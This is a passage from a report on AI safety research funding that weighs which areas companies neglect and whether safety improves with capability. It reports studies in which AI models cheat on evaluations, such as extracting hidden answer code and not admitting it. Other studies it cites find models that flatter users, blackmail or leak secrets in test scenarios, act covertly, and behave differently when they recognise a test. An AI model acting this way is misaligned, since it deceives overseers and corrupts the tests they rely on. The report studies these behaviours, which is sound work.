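Evaluation is not neglected in the ordinary sense. Companies publish on it, use it to decide what to release, and face pressure from regulators to do it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and varied outside testers. Specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research also test for dangerous capabilities. Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks, more than twice Schmidt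 Sciences' first round.

The better argument for Schmidt Sciences' choice is that companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. A company might even want a model to look less capable than it is, to avoid stricter rules. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommended that governments and philanthropists support evaluation research regardless of how much companies do. Paying companies or their contractors to do more of it wouldn't remove the conflict, because a contractor that designs hard tests may lose customers.

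There does seem to be a gap in research on whether tests predict real behaviour. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort papers on testing and evaluation, and estimated that only 15–35% dealt substantively with what happens after release. The estimate is rough, and the share was no higher for universities than for companies. Companies keep the conversation logs and incident reports that such work requires, so outside researchers rarely have them. A grant can fund a professor's team for three years without giving it the data it needs. Schmidt Sciences might need to get its grantees access to this data as well as fund them.

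The evidence that companies neglect alignment theory is based more on testimony than on counts. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid slow, speculative methods. OpenAI and Resolution's founders have made statements about theory that roughly agree with this, though each had their own motives. The area was probably neglected in 2025, but it has been considerably less so since July 2026, when Resolution's $160 million grant exceeded the four programmes' combined total.

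The specialists were lukewarm about some of this research. Debate ranked in the top half of the list, but the study of why training favours some solutions over others ranked second to last. The UK institute had included a version of that question in its learning theory agenda. Only three people rated the topic, so its low ranking justifies little more than closer scrutiny of such proposals.

The case for neglect is weakest for robustness, at least in chatbots. A company loses customers when its product behaves bizarrely, as Microsoft learned when Sydney, an alter ego of its Bing chatbot, threatened users. Companies also need robustness to sell AI for high-stakes uses, and they probably do more work on it than their published papers show.

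The National Science Foundation mostly funded research on robots, vehicles and power systems, however, and neither study covers those in much depth. The 2024 count covered three companies best known for language models, not carmakers or robot manufacturers. The survey listed four areas of safety outside language models, including robotics, but too few people rated them for O'Brien and colleagues to rank any. Control theory, the background of many of the foundation's grantees, ranked 72nd out of 76, but the survey was mainly about language models. So it is unclear whether companies neglected the foundation's area. Carmakers have obvious reasons to prevent crashes, but less reason to pay for general methods that every rival could use.

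### Gaps that companies have started to fill

Multi-agent safety best combined neglect and promise in 2024, but none of the four programmes had made it their main focus. The company count included no papers on it, and the specialists ranked tests for groups of AI agents 7th and the security of such groups 8th. The joint call of 2026 addressed the area, with Google DeepMind among the funders. That suggests a company was willing to pay for some of the research, but it also fits the prediction that no company would do enough alone.

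AI control, which also had no company papers in the 2024 count, changed faster. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take it up if outsiders showed that it worked, because their incentives did not discourage it. Researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research developed the approach with philanthropic money, and by spring 2025 Google DeepMind had endorsed it. When the Alignment Project included control in its agenda that summer, the area was already less neglected than a year earlier.

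## Would the chosen areas improve anyway as AI gets more capable?

Even in an area companies neglect, a grant may achieve little if the problem would shrink anyway as models improve. Researchers have examined this for many chatbot tests by measuring how closely scores correlate with model capability. They have no such correlations for proofs or alignment theory, so the evidence there is more indirect.

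### What the 2024 measurements found

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues scored 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. A single capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results on general benchmarks. They compared that score with the models' results on a range of safety tests, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

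| Safety property | Test | Capability correlation, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not flattering users | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
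| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half the safety tests tracked capability closely. The high figures in the table come mostly from tests of what a model knows, and the low or negative ones from tests of what it tends to do or could help with. A more capable model does better on a moral quiz because it knows more about morality, but more capable models also flattered users more. Ren and colleagues thought this distinction might be useful but warned against relying on it without measuring. On these figures, a funder in 2024 had much better reason to pay for work on flattery than on moral knowledge.

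The result can also depend on how researchers score a test. A model is well calibrated if its answers are right about 70% of the time when it gives them 70% confidence. Suppose Model A is perfectly calibrated, giving every answer 60% confidence and getting 60% right, while Model B is slightly overconfident, giving 95% confidence and getting 90% right. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Model A gets 0.24 and Model B gets 0.09, so Model B scores better despite its worse calibration because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at about 0.96 in chat models, while a measure of calibration alone correlated at only 0.20.

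### What later studies changed

The models in that study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now far behind the leading ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that ranked the models reliably. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability scores than to one another. The patterns held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so the 2024 study's main finding still holds for at least one newer generation of models.

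But the results weaken the idea that one correlation with capability can describe a whole safety area. Tests with the same label often gave different rankings of which models were safest. Two tests that used an AI judge to mark free-form answers were more likely to give similar rankings than two tests of the same concept.

They also found that models' accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of bias, correlated more strongly with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias tests. A typical question describes two people who go to the gym together and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Companies often publish this score as their only evidence on bias.

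Studies of behaviour have mostly found weaker links between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models in fictional scenarios where they could use blackmail or leak secrets. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was −0.16 among 40 models, but the data were too noisy to establish whether the link had really weakened.

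Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. The study can't establish the cause, but we would expect this if safety depends a lot on how each company trains its models. If so, waiting for more capable models is not a reliable way to improve their behaviour.

### Formal guarantees

ARIA's approach requires someone to write a model of a system's surroundings, write a specification and find a proof. AI has become far better at finding proofs, and by autumn 2026 AI systems had produced machine-checked proofs that settled major open problems. A grant to train a better prover would now be largely redundant, so ARIA's decision to cancel its machine-learning award looks wise.

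Solving famous open problems doesn't involve the other two jobs, though. Mathematicians agreed on the exact statement of each problem long before anyone proved it, but there is no agreed statement of what makes a power grid safe.

*VeriContest* (2026) tests these skills separately on programming-competition problems. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote a correct program from a plain description 97.5% of the time but a correct formal specification only 57.2% of the time. Even a perfect prover relying on GPT-5.5's specifications would therefore lack a correct one for about 43% of such problems. The gap was far wider for Qwen 3.6, an openly available model, which scored 82.5% on programs and 0.4% on specifications.

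GPT-5.5 came first on both tasks, and models that write good code often write better specifications. Specification writing for ordinary software therefore seems to be improving with general capability, though from a much lower base. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap since May. But competition problems are short and have already been cleared of the ambiguity that makes real specifications hard to write.

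*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026) tested how well AI models write specifications for C programs from a plain-language requirement and the program's interface. For one group of fairly complex programs, only 5 of the models' 663 specifications passed verification, and for the most complex group none did. Stronger models did better, but results also depended heavily on whether the models could see the program's code.

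This help can defeat the purpose of verification. Suppose the code that controls a town's water tank has a bug that lets 105 cubic metres into a tank that holds 100. An AI that works out the specification from the code might write that the volume must never exceed 105. The proof would then succeed, but the tank would still overflow. The rate of successful verification could therefore rise partly because specifications describe what the code does instead of what its owners need.

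It is also hard to tell which skill is improving. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that some benchmarks require a specification, a program and a proof together, so a failure could come from any of the three.

These studies all concern software, so they don't show whether AI can model the physical world or an organisation. Much of what ARIA's HASH team learned from its interviews about pharmaceutical supply chains was probably not in any model's training data. Better AI could turn the interviews into mathematics faster, but somebody would still have to conduct them. ARIA's funding for specifications and auditing is therefore much less likely to be redundant than funding for a prover would have been, especially outside ordinary software.

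### Evaluation may get harder

For evaluation, the equivalent question is whether better models are easier to test. The evidence from 2026 suggests that they are often harder.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

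| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | About 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The middle estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests at least some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The institute suspects that training methods affect cheating more than capability does. It also found that models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and called it wrong less than half the time when asked. Staff have to review transcripts by hand, which slows testing while new models arrive quickly. Even if the rate of cheating stays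 the same, more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to spot.

Models are also getting better at telling a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. It scored them by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5.

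Each newer closed model beat the older ones from the same company. The study had three models each from Anthropic and OpenAI and two from Google, so the chance of all three sequences falling in order by luck is 1 in 72. Anthropic's oldest entry was also its smallest, so size may explain some of the rise. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that internal signs of test recognition grew with model size across 15 models. "Predictably" is too strong, because the main analysis left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the pattern.

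A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models do by themselves. AISI found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could tell the difference when asked.

Models' awareness of being tested seems to affect their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also notes that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

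Research on a safety problem can look redundant when it isn't, because newer models may be better at recognising tests. Suppose two models both refuse 90% of requests for help with fraud, in real use and in tests they don't recognise, and 99% when they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 30% of tests and the newer one 90%, the older model will refuse about 93% of test requests and the newer one about 98%, even though they behave the same in real use.

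| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in real use | 90% | 90% |
| Tests it recognises | 30% | 90% |
| Refusals in testing | 92.7% | 98.1% |

If a safety score rose with capability but customers were no safer, a funder might wrongly conclude that the problem was going away on its own. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises a similar worry about a real case. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

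More capable AI also helps the testers. AISI uses an AI monitor to search long transcripts for cheating, which people could not do at that scale. Still, of the areas the four funders chose, evaluation seems the least likely to improve on its own, because more capable models are also harder to evaluate.

### Reliability and robustness

The best recent evidence on reliability comes from a Princeton University study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 simulated conversations with airline customers. The researchers ran each task five times, and also reworded instructions and made tools fail. Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving helped fund the study.

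One of the measures, outcome consistency, shows how reliability differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on task $t$ in a share $\hat p_t$ of its attempts, its consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

Two agents can each succeed in 60% of attempts but differ widely in consistency. An agent that always solves the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four has a consistency of 1, while an agent that solves each task in three out of five attempts scores only 0.04. The first agent's owner can learn which tasks to give it, but the second's owner has to check all of its work.

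Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on the assistant tasks. The parts moved at different speeds:

- Calibration improved noticeably, and the best recent models broke fewer rules, such as those about checking a customer's identity.
- Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
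- Agents coped well when tools failed, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions.
- Agents' ability to tell their own successes from their failures improved on customer service but not on the assistant tasks.

The overall figure may even overstate the newer models' improvement. A third of it is a Brier score, which tends to improve with accuracy, so some of the small rise probably comes from ordinary capability gains.

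On any fixed task, enough capability must eventually bring reliability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a consistency of 0.64, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has 0.96. But people give better agents harder jobs, where the success rate drops again. A general method for making agents consistent would be useful on each new set of jobs, so it is not obviously redundant. The Princeton study used only two sets of tasks and one software set-up for each, and companies have released stronger models since, so reliability could have begun to improve faster.

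This evidence is indirect for the National Science Foundation's robots, vehicles and power systems. Ren and colleagues' results for image classifiers are more relevant but less encouraging. Accuracy on naturally difficult photographs correlated with ordinary accuracy at 0.98, while resistance to images an attacker had deliberately altered correlated at −0.42. The foundation excluded deliberate attacks, so by this measure it left out the more neglected kind of robustness and kept the kind that improves anyway as classifiers get better.

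That verdict would be too harsh on the programme, because it asked for evidence that a system stays within stated limits. Better average results on hard photographs don't provide that evidence. A classifier's accuracy on such photographs could rise from 60% to 90%, and its owner would still not know when it was about to fail. The correlation counts more against a project whose only goal is a higher score under difficult conditions.

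### Alignment theory

Nobody can yet calculate a capability correlation for most alignment theory, because the calculation needs a score for each model. A theorem about debate between AI systems, for example, concerns a training method, and whether it is true doesn't depend on which models exist.

Ren and colleagues examined scalable oversight, the research area that includes debate. They used two question sets common in this research, one on graduate-level science and one on long reading passages. Models' scores correlated with capability at 0.78 and 0.89. The researchers concluded that the area's benchmarks mostly measure capability.

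This criticism is fair for a project that offers only higher scores on those questions. But debate researchers use hard questions to test whether a weak judge can reach the right answer with help, which a model's own score doesn't measure.

A better measurement would keep the judge the same and change the debaters. Suppose a judge gets 60% of hard questions right alone. After watching two copies of a model debate, the judge gets 72% right with a weak model, 70% with a better one and 64% with the best. The benefit of debate shrinks from 12 points to 4 as the debaters improve, so waiting for better models would make things worse. We would expect roughly this pattern if strong debaters learned to make arguments whose flaws nobody can find. If the benefit grew instead, there would be less reason to pay for theoretical repairs. Even then, the trend might not continue in the systems the theory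 is mainly about, which are much stronger than any that researchers can test now.

AI could also make these grants redundant by doing the research itself. Some of the UK AI Security Institute's questions are precise mathematical problems, such as whether the estimator in a debate needs more computing power than the prover. AI systems that settle famous open problems may well settle some of these. That weakens the case for paying a person for years to prove one well-defined theorem more than it weakens the case for paying people to work out which theorems would matter for real AI systems. Similarly, better theorem provers would still leave ARIA with the problem of specifications.

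### Why a funder can't just ask for the number

Many proposals concern a property that has no accepted test. Ren and colleagues left out anomaly detection, transparency and trojans (also called backdoors) because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. Yet the National Science Foundation funded work on detecting unusual data, and the UK institute's agenda included backdoors. Neglected areas are often too young to have benchmarks, so this measurement is often unavailable where funders most want it.

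Where a test exists, an applicant may be able to choose a convenient number. R-Judge asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, Wang and colleagues found that its headline score correlated at 0.76 with a broad test of knowledge. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels correctly, correlated at only 0.16. The first figure suggests that a project on judging agents' actions would be redundant, but an applicant could cite the second to argue that it wouldn't be. The headline score also has a more basic flaw, because a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

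The choice of models matters just as much. Wang and colleagues found a correlation for specificity of 0.85 on the first nine models they tested, but only 0.16 on 20. They also thought at first that models good at judging harmless records were worse at refusing harmful tasks, because the correlation was −0.64 on seven models, but it was 0.02 on 18. A quarter of the random groups of seven they drew from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so reviewers should give very little weight to a correlation from seven models.

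A rank correlation ignores the size of the improvement, so even a correct and stable one can mislead. Suppose ten increasingly capable generations of a medical chatbot score 60.0%, 60.1%, 60.2% and so on up to 60.9% on a safety test. The capability correlation is 1, but at that rate a hospital that needs 99% would have to wait about 380 more generations. Ren and colleagues also looked at how steeply safety scores rose with capability, and a funder should too.

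Successful safety research can produce a high correlation between safety and capability. If a grant led to a training method that stopped chatbots from flattering people, and the companies with the best models adopted it first, a reviewer might later conclude that flattery disappears as models improve. Ren and colleagues accept that a widely used technique can tie a safety property to capability in this way, and they see it as a reason to move on to other problems. That is sensible when choosing the next grant, but it doesn't mean the earlier grant was a mistake.

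Correlations can still help funders spot capability work that researchers describe as safety work to please grantmakers, a risk Ren and colleagues identified. Checking takes fairly little work when the applicant's test already exists. Desai and colleagues published their models' answers and scores, so an applicant could run a new test on some of the same models and compare the rankings. Ideally, the funder would choose the models and ask for results under every standard scoring method, so that applicants can't pick the most flattering result. If a project's test or method doesn't exist yet, the funder has to rely on a forecast of what ordinary models will be able to do by the time the work is finished.
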